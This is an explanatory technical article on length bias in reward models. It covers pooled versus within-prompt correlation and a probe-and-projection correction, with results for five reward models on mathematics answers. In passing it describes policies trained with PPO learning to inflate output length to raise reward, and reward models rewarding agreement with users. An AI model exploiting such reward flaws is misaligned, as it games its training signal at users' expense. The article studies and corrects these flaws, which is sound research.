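# Removing length bias from reward models with linear probes and representation projection

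## Reward models, length bias and how reliance on length is measured

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of language models use these numbers in place of human judges, who are too slow and expensive to read millions of answers. One of the best-documented faults of reward models is length bias, a difference in reward that length causes while quality stays fixed. The bias can favour either long or short answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) proposed removing it from already trained reward models by finding the direction in the model's internal representation that separates long answers from short ones and deleting the component along that direction. Judging such a correction requires a clear definition of "depends on length", because two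 common measures of the dependence can have opposite signs for the same model.

### Training and use

Developers build most reward models by adding a linear layer with a single output to a language model that already follows instructions. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) write this as $r_\theta(x,y) = g_\psi(f_\phi(x,y))$. The network $f_\phi$ turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a vector of activations called the hidden state, and the final layer $g_\psi$, called the reward head, turns that vector into the reward. The head is linear, so the reward is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, and editing those entries changes the reward predictably.

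The training data consist of pairs. An annotator, human or machine, compares two responses to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts two scores into a probability that the first response wins:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

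where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A gap of 1 between the scores corresponds to a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 to 88%. Training adjusts the weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over pairs with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt enters the loss. Add 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt and the loss stays exactly where it was.

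The finished model has two main uses. In best-of-N selection, a language model samples N responses to a prompt and the one with the highest reward becomes the answer. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, for instance, drew 16 candidates per prompt and let each of 113 reward models pick its favourite. Nothing about the language model changes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback goes further and updates the language model's own weights so that it produces high-scoring responses, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The objective is

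$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the model it started from. The second term, a Kullback-Leibler divergence with weight $\beta$, penalizes drift from $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$.

Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning both optimize for high reward model scores, so they favor any feature that raises the score. If length raises it, best-of-N selection returns longer answers and reinforcement learning trains the model to write them.

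### How length gets into the reward

The preference data mildly favour long answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three datasets: WebGPT, with human judgments of long-form answers; Stack, with upvotes on technical questions; and RLCD, with synthetic dialogue preferences. Always choosing the longer answer matches the labels 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time, respectively. The paper's reward models, trained on these data, depended on length far more than would be expected from such a mild bias. Among eight responses to the same input, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

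They explain the amplification by tracking individual training pairs over several epochs. On most pairs the reward model never became confident in either direction. It became confident mainly on pairs where the longer answer had won, and its confident mistakes were overwhelmingly on pairs where the shorter answer had won. The model seems to have learned mostly from a small set of easy examples in which the longer answer was preferred. Balancing the data by length was therefore an unreliable fix. On Stack it reduced the correlation with length to −0.09, while accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, still well above chance. On WebGPT the correlation also vanished, but accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62.

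PPO training on reward models that correlate with length produced longer outputs, with the average on WebGPT growing from 100 to 230 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues compared outputs of similar length from before and after training, only about 2% of the reward gain on WebGPT remained, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They also replaced the reward model with a score based only on length, $1 - |\mathrm{len}(y)/L - 1|$, where $L$ is a target length. The model trained on this score beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, while the model trained on the learned reward beat it in 58% and 63%, respectively.

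That last result calls for some caution because the judges were language models, which may themselves favour length. But they were not simply choosing the longer answer, since sampling eight answers and keeping the longest won only 48% on WebGPT, even though its outputs were longer than those of the length-trained model. The experiments also used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and reward models have improved a good deal since.

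### Length that readers want

Length carries some information about quality, so removing all of its influence from a reward model may be the wrong correction. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits response quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of content, estimated with conditional entropy, and it grows as responses get longer. With GPT-4 as judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. Repeating the same answer three times, which adds words but no information, pushed the win rate below 50%. These results come from language models acting as judges and do not automatically carry over to reward models, but they give a reason why a sound scorer might show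 some correlation with length.

The length people want also depends on the question. Bu and colleagues note that people tend to want detail when they ask for an "explain like I'm five" account, but little beyond the answer when they ask what makes garlic spicy. They tested two earlier remedies on WebGPT, one that balances the data and one that gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. Both reduced the correlation with length from 0.51 to slightly below zero, but they also lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 59.1% and 57.9%. Bu and colleagues call this overcorrection because they think the remedies suppressed a legitimate preference.

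Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, interpret the same kind of drop differently. The chosen answer is the longer one in 58% of their test pairs, so a model that ranks by length alone gets 58% right. Some loss of accuracy should therefore be expected when a model stops relying on length. The disagreement is about whether annotators pick long answers because those answers serve them better or because length impresses them. Accuracy on the annotators' own labels cannot settle this, but pairs that hold length or content constant can. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, build such pairs for training, some with similar content and different lengths, and others with similar lengths and different content.

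In a controlled comparison of this sort, Fein and colleagues lengthened correct answers to school mathematics problems without changing the result. They found that several recent reward models penalize verbosity rather than reward it, and sometimes score a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one. Subtracting points for length would worsen this bias.

### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

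Outside controlled pairs, researchers usually report reliance on length as a correlation between length and reward. For $M$ prompts with several responses each, write $\ell_{mi}$ and $r_{mi}$ for the length and reward of response $i$ to prompt $m$. The pooled correlation puts all responses to all prompts into one set. The within-prompt correlation looks at the responses to one prompt at a time and then averages over prompts:

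$$\rho_{\text{pooled}} = \mathrm{corr}_{m,i}(\ell_{mi}, r_{mi}), \qquad \rho_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{corr}_i(\ell_{mi}, r_{mi}).$$

The 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT is a within-prompt figure.

A case with four responses shows how far apart the two can be.

| Prompt | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 |
| A | 200 | 1 |
| B | 500 | 5 |
| B | 600 | 4 |

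For each prompt, the longer response gets the lower reward, so each within-prompt correlation is −1. Across all four responses, the mean length is 350 and the mean reward is 3. The products of each response's deviations in length and reward sum to 250 + 300 + 300 + 250 = 1,100. The squared deviations sum to 170,000 for length and 10 for reward, so the pooled correlation is $1100/\sqrt{170000 \times 10} \approx +0.84$. It is positive because prompt B has longer responses and higher rewards on average. This difference between the prompts contributes +1,200 to the 1,100, while the differences within the prompts contribute −100.

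Best-of-N selection compares only responses to the same prompt. In this example it picks the shorter response both times, as the within-prompt correlation of −1 suggests, despite the pooled correlation of +0.84. Subtracting 3 from both rewards for prompt B lowers the pooled correlation to −0.24 but changes neither the selected responses nor the within-prompt correlation. The Bradley-Terry loss also stays the same, since it too compares only responses to the same prompt. So does the optimum of the reinforcement-learning objective above, because adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the differences between them. The pooled correlation therefore depends partly on a per-prompt constant that training does not determine and that has no effect on selection.

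Fein and colleagues make this argument for preferring the within-prompt correlation, and their data show that the gap also occurs beyond small examples. They sampled 64 responses per prompt for a set of everyday instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models, and scored them with five reward models. The pooled correlation averaged 0.316 in absolute value across the five models, while the within-prompt correlation averaged 0.10. The pooled correlation alone would make these models seem three times as dependent on length as they are when their scores are used to pick an answer.

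The within-prompt figure also has limits. Because it is an average, it can be zero for a model that favours longer responses on half the prompts and shorter ones on the other half. Pearson correlation measures only linear association, but Zhao and colleagues found that reward rises steeply with length among short responses, levels off among longer ones and sometimes falls among the longest. A positive value does not by itself show bias, since the longer responses to a prompt may be better.

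### Five reward models

Fein and colleagues use the same five reward models in all their experiments. The oldest is a 2023 model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, and is built on the DeBERTa text encoder. Below, "DeBERTa" refers to this reward model.

Three of the reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. Skywork-Llama-8B starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Skywork-Qwen-8B from Qwen3-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B from Qwen3-0.6B. They share a training recipe, so differences among them probably come from the base model. Liu and colleagues used only the Bradley-Terry objective, with no term for length, so any penalty on verbosity must have come from the data or the base model. They also tested sensitivity to style on a benchmark that varies how right and wrong answers are presented. Skywork-Llama-8B's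 accuracy fell from 97.0% in the easy condition to 86.5% in the hard one, while Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's fell much further, from 90.3% to 54.8%.

The fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, also starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Malik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained it and other models while building RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one good response out of four. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored 72.8% on the benchmark, while Skywork-Llama-8B had the highest score in the table, 84.1%.

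Before any correction, Fein and colleagues measured these correlations between reward and length:

| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within-prompt, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.611 | +0.168 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.369 | −0.061 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.267 | +0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.296 | +0.065 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.465 | +0.088 |

The columns come from different responses, and the first uses rank correlation while the second uses Pearson's, so the sizes are only loosely comparable, but the order is still informative. Skywork-Llama-8B looks the least length-dependent of the five in the first column and is second only to DeBERTa in the second. The correlation for AllenAI-Llama-8B changes sign between the columns.

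The newer models penalize verbosity in controlled mathematics pairs, but neither column shows this. Even among 64 sampled answers to each mathematics question, the four newer models have within-prompt correlations between −0.024 and +0.030, which makes them look almost neutral to length (DeBERTa has +0.297). One plausible reason is that sampled answers to the same question probably differ only modestly in length, while a deliberate rewrite can make an answer two or three times as long.

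## Finding a length direction and projecting it out

Fein and colleagues build a length probe from the same rewritten mathematics answers that reveal a reward model's bias for or against verbosity. They record the model's hidden state for each long and each short answer, average each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to a unit vector. They then remove the component along this vector from every hidden state before the reward head computes a score. The reward model needs no further training, and the only labels are which answers are long and which are short.

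### Long and short answers to the same question

The questions come from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve each problem 100 times, checked the results and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. They then told the same model to rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length, with the same final answer. The originals average 171 words and the rewrites 477. The probe uses only these two versions. The incorrect solutions are used later, when the reward model chooses between correct and incorrect answers.

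Using the same questions for both groups matters because a hidden state contains information about much more than length, such as the topic and the language. Suppose the long answers came mostly from history questions and the short ones from arithmetic. The difference between the averages would then be partly a difference between history and arithmetic. If every question contributes one long answer with hidden state $h_i^+$ and one short answer with hidden state $h_i^-$, the difference between the averages equals the average difference within pairs:

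$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^+ - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_i^+ - h_i^-\big).$$

Whatever the question adds equally to both hidden states cancels.

The rewrite changes more than length, and pairing cannot cancel those other changes. The instruction asked for more explanation, thorough detail on each step and additional context, so the long answers are also more thorough and probably read more like a teacher's. The probe that Fein and colleagues built for expressions of uncertainty uses a cleaner contrast, in which one version gives an answer directly and the other puts "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the same answer. Length does not allow such a clean contrast, because it is hard to make a text much longer without adding content, and padding an answer with repetition would make it odd in another way.

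Fein and colleagues built a new probe for the everyday instructions in AlpacaEval because they found that the data used to build a probe matters for open-ended tasks. They sampled 64 responses to each of 293 prompts from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model. They put the two longest responses to each prompt in one group and the two shortest in another, for 586 responses per group. The differences in length arose naturally, but this method doesn't control for quality. The small model's shortest response to a prompt may be a refusal or a failed attempt, and its longest may ramble.

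### One vector per answer

A language model computes a hidden state for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. Fein and colleagues use the final layer's hidden state at the last non-padding token (padding is filler that makes texts in a batch equal in length). Models such as Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's state can therefore reflect the whole response.

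In the usual design, the reward head computes the reward from this same vector, so any influence of length on the score must pass through it, including influence from earlier layers. This makes it possible to correct the bias at the last step, but a correction there does not explain how the network detects that a response is long. Fein and colleagues call their approach "mechanistic reward shaping", using "mechanistic" to mean only that removing a specific direction causes a measurable change in the reward.

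### Why a direction, and why a difference of means

The reason for expecting a single vector to capture length is the linear representation hypothesis, which Fein and colleagues take from Park, Choe and Veitch (2024). According to the hypothesis, high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's representation space. A simple version for length would be

$$h \approx h_0 + c\,d,$$

where $d$ is a fixed vector, $c$ grows with the length of the response and $h_0$ covers everything else. If this held exactly, and the paired answers differed in nothing but length, each within-pair difference would be a multiple of $d$. Averaging over many pairs would also recover $d$ from noisy hidden states, as long as the noise did not favour one group.

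Fein and colleagues treat the projection only as a first-order correction, useful wherever the main part of a bias is roughly linear, even if some of the bias remains. They sort biases by whether removing a direction works in practice, but don't conclude that the biases it works on are strictly linear. In a separate test, they measure how much length information is left after one removal using iterative nullspace projection, which trains a classifier, removes its direction and trains again.

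With $n_+$ long answers and $n_-$ short ones, the length probe is

$$p = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}, \qquad \mu_+ = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_i h_i^+, \quad \mu_- = \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_j h_j^-.$$

A trained classifier would also yield a direction that separates the groups. Fein and colleagues prefer the difference of means because AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025), ranked it best at detecting concepts in a model's activations. But detecting a concept is a different task from deleting it, and a geometric argument supports using the difference of means for deletion more directly.

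A classifier is trained to separate the groups with the fewest errors, so it gives less weight to directions in which the answers vary widely for other reasons. Suppose the group averages differ by (3, 4), but the answers scatter so much along the second axis that the classifier's direction is close to (1, 0). Removing that direction from every hidden state leaves the averages about (0, 4) apart, and the reward head can still use that gap. Removing the difference of means leaves no gap between the averages. The difference of means also requires no optimization and has no settings to tune.

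Most earlier work with such vectors adds them to a language model's activations to steer what it writes. Fein and colleagues cite a smaller group of studies that remove directions instead. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed them from a tweet classifier to reduce unwanted biases, and Casademunt and colleagues (2025) removed them while fine-tuning language models, to keep training from producing misaligned behaviour.

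### Deleting the component along the probe

The dot product $p \cdot h$ measures how far a hidden state extends along the probe. The projection subtracts that much of $p$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

Because $p$ is a unit vector, the new coordinate along the probe is $p \cdot h_{\text{null}} = (1-\alpha)(p \cdot h)$. At $\alpha = 1$ it is zero for every response, at 0.5 it is half the original, and at 1.5 it is half the original with the opposite sign. Components perpendicular to $p$ do not change. The reward head then computes the reward from $h_{\text{null}}$ instead of $h$. For one probe, this adds only a dot product and a subtraction, which take negligible compute compared with running the model.

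The projection is the same whichever group counts as positive, because swapping long and short turns $p$ into $-p$, and the two minus signs in $(p \cdot h)\,p$ cancel.

Fein and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ for length and for every other bias except one, the reward models' preference for answers that state high confidence. For that experiment, they appended a label of low, medium or high confidence to answers and noted which label the reward model scored highest. They then correlated this label with whether the reward model had picked the correct answer. A higher correlation means the preferred label better predicts correctness.

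| Reward model | No projection | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal more than doubles the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cuts it by over 60% for both Llama-based models, which do best at half strength. Fein and colleagues suggest that these two models' preference for confident answers already carried information about correctness, which full removal discarded. The best strength therefore depends on the reward model, and finding it requires labelled examples. They did not compare different strengths for length, so we don't know whether a partial length correction would sometimes work better than a full one.

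### Removing several directions at once

A developer may want to correct for length, uncertainty and answer position together, using one or more probes for each. The probes will rarely be perpendicular. For instance, the hedged answers in the uncertainty pairs are seven words longer than the direct ones, so the uncertainty probe may also point slightly along the length direction. Subtracting each probe's component separately would then remove the shared part more than once.

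Suppose the probes are $p_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $p_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the hidden state is $h = (5, 5, 2)$. The probes span the plane of the first two axes, so removing everything in that plane should leave (0, 0, 2). The components of $h$ along the probes are $(p_1 \cdot h)\,p_1 = (5, 0, 0)$ and $(p_2 \cdot h)\,p_2 = 7p_2 = (4.2, 5.6, 0)$. Subtracting both from $h$ gives (−4.2, −0.6, 2), which overshoots zero on the first two axes.

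Fein and colleagues avoid this with the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which keeps the first probe and strips from each later probe whatever the earlier ones already cover. In the example it subtracts $(p_1 \cdot p_2)\,p_1 = (0.6, 0, 0)$ from $p_2$, which leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and scales this to (0, 1, 0). With $K$ perpendicular unit vectors the projection becomes

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k \cdot h)\,p_k,$$

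and for the example at $\alpha = 1$ it gives (0, 0, 2), as it should. The order of the probes does not affect the outcome, since a single $\alpha$ applies to everything in the space they span.

### The same correction as an edit to the reward head

Suppose the reward head is linear, with weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$, so that $r = w \cdot h + b$. Putting the projected hidden state into this formula gives

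$$r_{\text{new}} = w \cdot \big(h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p\big) + b = r - \alpha\,(w \cdot p)(p \cdot h).$$

The terms can also be grouped around $h$:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \big(w - \alpha\,(w \cdot p)\,p\big) \cdot h + b.$$

Projecting every hidden state has the same effect as replacing the reward head $w$ once with $w' = w - \alpha(w \cdot p)p$. A developer can store $w'$ and run the model as before, with no extra computation. At $\alpha = 1$, $w'$ is the closest vector to $w$ that is perpendicular to $p$, so this is the smallest change to the head that stops the reward from depending on $p \cdot h$.

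The size and sign of the correction depend on $w \cdot p$. A larger coordinate along the probe raises the reward when $w \cdot p$ is positive and lowers it when $w \cdot p$ is negative, and the projection removes the effect in either case. The same procedure can therefore correct both the older DeBERTa model, which favours long answers, and the newer models that penalize verbosity, and it doesn't require knowing the direction of a model's bias beforehand.

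If $w$ is perpendicular to $p$, the projection doesn't change any scores. This can happen even when the hidden states perfectly separate long answers from short ones, because a reward model may represent length without using it. How accurately a probe detects length therefore doesn't measure how much length affects the reward.

A small cosine between $w$ and $p$ can still matter. Llama-3.1-8B has hidden states with 4,096 entries, and two random directions in a space that large are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. Removing a random direction would therefore leave the head almost unchanged. But long and short answers can lie far apart along $p$, so even a small $w \cdot p$ can produce a noticeable difference in reward.

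### A worked example

In a two-dimensional example, the long responses have the average hidden state (4, 5) and the short ones have (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its norm, 5, gives the probe $p = (0.6, 0.8)$. The reward head is $w = (2, 1)$, with no constant term.

A short answer A has the hidden state (3, 1) and a long answer B has (2.5, 3). Before any correction, A scores $2 \times 3 + 1 = 7$ and B scores $2 \times 2.5 + 3 = 8$, so the reward model ranks B above A.

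The coordinates along the probe are $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$ for A and $0.6 \times 2.5 + 0.8 \times 3 = 3.9$ for B. Full projection turns A into $(3, 1) - 2.6\,p = (1.44, -1.08)$ and B into $(2.5, 3) - 3.9\,p = (0.16, -0.12)$. The original head scores these vectors 1.8 and 0.2, so A now ranks above B.

Editing the head gives the same result. Since $w \cdot p = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$, the new head is $(2, 1) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$. The new head applied to the original hidden states gives $0.8 \times 3 - 0.6 \times 1 = 1.8$ for A and $0.8 \times 2.5 - 0.6 \times 3 = 0.2$ for B.

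For other strengths, A scores $7 - 5.2\alpha$ and B scores $8 - 7.8\alpha$:

| α | Score of A (short) | Score of B (long) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 8 | B |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 4.1 | A |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | A |
| 1.5 | −0.8 | −3.7 | A |

The preference changes at $\alpha = 1/2.6 \approx 0.38$. Both scores fall a lot, but the ranking changes only because B's score falls 2.6 points more than A's at full strength.

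For any linear head, full projection gives the two groups used to build the probe the same average reward. In this example, the original head scores the average long response at 13 and the average short one at 3, while the edited head scores both at 0.2. The averages become equal because $\mu_+ - \mu_-$ is a multiple of $p$ and $w'$ is perpendicular to $p$.

That guarantee holds for any two groups of answers, so closing the gap in average reward on the probe's own answers is not evidence that the correction works. The evidence has to come from other answers. Forcing the averages to be equal is also only right if the two groups deserve equal rewards. This is a reasonable assumption for the mathematics answers, which are correct in both versions. It is harder to defend for the AlpacaEval probe, where the longest responses to a prompt may on average be better than the shortest.

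Even when long and short versions have the same average reward, the long version can score higher on one question and the short version on another. Reward and length may still be correlated after the projection, even among the responses used to fit the probe.

### What else the projection removes

The correction is proportional to $p \cdot h$ and does not use the token count, so two responses of equal length can receive different corrections. In the worked example, a short answer with the hidden state (6.5, 0) would have a coordinate of 3.9, the same as the long answer B, and would lose the same 7.8 points.

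Projecting out $p$ also removes the influence that any other feature has through that coordinate. Thoroughness is a likely example for the mathematics probe, since the rewriting instruction asked for it. If thoroughness raises both the reward and $p \cdot h$, the projection removes part of the reward for thoroughness along with the reward for length. Under the linear representation hypothesis, concepts have directions, but the directions for length and thoroughness could still be close together.

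Fein and colleagues found a clear case of such damage with a different bias, toward agreeing with the user. They built an agreement probe from answers that repeat a user's suggestion and answers that contradict it, whether or not the suggestion was right. On BigBench, a varied collection of tasks, removing this direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B cut the rate at which the model accepted wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model got wrong by itself, the rate at which it accepted correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The direction contained both useful and harmful agreement, and the projection could not separate them.

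How much the same problem affects length depends on what else distinguishes the answers in the two groups and how strongly the reward head uses those differences, neither of which can be determined from the algebra.

### DeBERTa's nonlinear layer

The equivalence between projecting hidden states and editing the head requires that nothing nonlinear comes between the two. In DeBERTa something does. Hugging Face, the company behind the most widely used software library for open models, publishes the code for this family. To score a text, the code takes the final-layer hidden state of the first token, applies a dense layer (multiplication by a matrix $W$ and addition of a vector $a$), then an activation function $g$, and only then the linear output layer $v$:

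$$r = v \cdot g(Wh + a) + b.$$

The reward model, OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2*, loads through the library's sequence-classification interface. OpenAssistant lists it under the DeBERTa-v2 architecture, so it computes its scores this way. The original DeBERTa code uses GELU as its default activation, a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero.

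With such a function in between, the effect of the projection depends on the rest of the hidden state. Suppose removing the length component lowers one input to GELU by 1. The output falls by about 1.04 if that input was 3, but changes by only about 0.004 if it was −3. A single number like $w \cdot p$ therefore can't describe how the reward changes with the length coordinate, and the sign of the change may differ between responses. The projection still makes the average hidden states of long and short answers equal, but this no longer guarantees that their average rewards are equal.

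Editing the weights can still make the projection permanent. The first operation on $h$ is linear, with weight matrix $W$, so replacing $W$ with $W - \alpha\,(Wp)\,p^{\top}$ has the same effect as projecting $h$.

It is unclear from their paper exactly where Fein and colleagues apply the projection in DeBERTa. The paper describes applying it to the hidden state at the last non-padding token in all five models. In DeBERTa, editing only that token's final-layer state could not change the score, which depends on the first token. Yet the projection changes DeBERTa's rewards considerably in their experiments, so it must also affect the first token's state or something computed from it. If it acts on the output of the activation function, only the linear layer $v$ follows, and the head equivalence holds with $v$ in place of $w$. If it acts earlier, the equivalence fails for this model.

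## Concise and verbose answers to school mathematics problems

Fein and colleagues tested the projection on the same kind of mathematics answers they used to build the probe, plus incorrect solutions. For each GSM8K question, the reward model scores a concise correct answer, a verbose rewrite of it and an incorrect answer. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the correct answer scores higher than the incorrect one. They measure it once with the concise correct answer and once with the verbose one.

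The incorrect answers average 183.9 words and the concise correct ones 171.1, so length does little to help a reward model tell them apart. The verbose rewrites average 477.3 words, about 2.6 times as long as the incorrect answers. The incorrect answers are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own mistakes, and they probably resemble its correct answers in style. Each question needs at least one right and one wrong solution among 100 attempts, which excludes problems that the model always or never solves.

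Fein and colleagues require only that verbosity alone should not make a reward model prefer an incorrect answer. The reward may still depend on length. For example, a model may score the concise version of a correct solution above the verbose one, as many readers of a school problem would, as long as this preference does not outweigh correctness. Accuracy should then be the same for both versions.

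Write $r_c$, $r_v$ and $r_i$ for the rewards of the concise, verbose and incorrect answers. Leaving ties aside, the gap in accuracy is

$$P(r_v > r_i) - P(r_c > r_i) = P(r_c < r_i < r_v) - P(r_v < r_i < r_c).$$

Only questions where the incorrect answer's reward falls between those of the other two answers contribute to the gap. A gap of −25 points means the rewrite turns a right choice into a wrong one on at least a quarter of the questions. The gap is a net figure, so it can be zero even if verbosity helps a model on some questions and hurts it on equally many others.

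### Accuracy before and after the projection

Fein and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent. The gap is verbose minus concise accuracy, in percentage points.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 | −25.0 | −6.4 |
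| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 | −7.5 | −5.5 |

All five models had a statistically significant bias before the projection. The four newer ones penalized verbosity, AllenAI-Llama-8B most of all. It scored the incorrect answer above the correct one on 19% of questions when the correct answer was concise and on 44% when it was verbose.

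For AllenAI-Llama-8B and the two Qwen-based models, the projection closed about three quarters of the accuracy gap between concise and verbose answers. Almost all of the change came from higher accuracy on verbose answers, while accuracy on concise answers moved by less than a point. A useful correction should have this effect, since the models could still tell correct answers from incorrect ones and did so more evenly across the two styles.

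Skywork-Llama-8B gained only 2.1 points on verbose answers, which is not statistically significant. It had the smallest gap of the four newer models before the projection, but a larger one than either Qwen-based model afterwards. One possible reason is that full projection equalizes average rewards, which does not guarantee equal accuracy. Suppose the incorrect answers to three questions all score 0, the concise correct answers score 1, 1 and 1, and the verbose correct ones score −1, 2 and 2. Both versions average 1, but the concise answers outscore the incorrect ones on all three questions and the verbose answers on only two. If Skywork-Llama-8B's penalty varies between questions like this, the projection has little to correct. Such variation could also explain the smaller gaps that remain in the other models.

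### Overcorrection in recent reward models

Fein and colleagues interpret the negative gaps as overcorrection, meaning that an attempt to remove length bias has made the reward model penalize length. They trace it to training data that developers curated to eliminate a preference for verbose answers. Training seems to matter a great deal, because AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B start from the same language model but have gaps of −25.0 and −7.5 points. The starting model may matter too, since the three Skywork models share a training recipe but have gaps ranging from −7.5 to −13.9 points.

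It is less clear that the Skywork data contained a correction for length. In Liu and colleagues' pipeline, human annotators verify preference labels under a written protocol, and language models label further pairs using similar human-labelled examples as context. A later stage automatically selects pairs by their consistency with trained reward models. These steps are designed to make the labels reliable, not to balance response lengths. The annotators had guidelines for each kind of task, and may have preferred direct solutions to mathematics problems. The reward models' penalty for verbose answers could then be a reasonable preference for concise mathematics that grew strong enough to override correctness.

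The same models do not score elaborate answers lower on every benchmark. The style results that Liu and colleagues report come from *RM-Bench* (2024), which evaluated nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best at the time struggled to beat chance when style interfered. *AdaJudge* (2026) explains that each prompt has three correct and three incorrect responses, one of each in a concise style, in detailed plain text and in detailed text with markdown. The easy condition pairs a correct response with a plainer incorrect one, and the hard condition pairs a correct response with a more elaborate incorrect one. Skywork-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B both did better in the easy condition. Markdown probably accounts for some of that difference, but the direction of the effect is the opposite of the one on GSM8K.

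Reward models for mathematics don't generally penalize verbosity. *CoLD* (2025) describes redundant phrasing and wordy transitions as falsely associated with high rewards in process reward models, which score a solution step by step. It corrects for this with an explicit length penalty and a trained module that estimates the rest of the bias. Fein and colleagues give good evidence that these four reward models overcorrect for length on padded solutions to school problems, but their results don't establish that recent reward models penalize length in general.

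### DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose answers

DeBERTa has the opposite bias. Its accuracy on concise answers is 49.5%, about chance, so it cannot distinguish correct from incorrect answers to these questions when their lengths are similar. Its 83.7% accuracy on verbose answers must come largely from scoring the long rewrites higher. Always choosing the longer answer would do even better there, because the correct answer is nearly always longer.

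After the projection, DeBERTa's gap between verbose and concise accuracy is only 0.8 points, the smallest among the five models. But the gap shrank because verbose accuracy fell by 37.1 points, to near the level of concise accuracy. Concise accuracy also fell, by 3.7 points, which is not statistically significant. Removing a direction can uncover a signal that length had hidden, as it did for the newer models. DeBERTa had hardly any such signal on these questions, so the projection revealed that it was a weak reward model but did not improve it.

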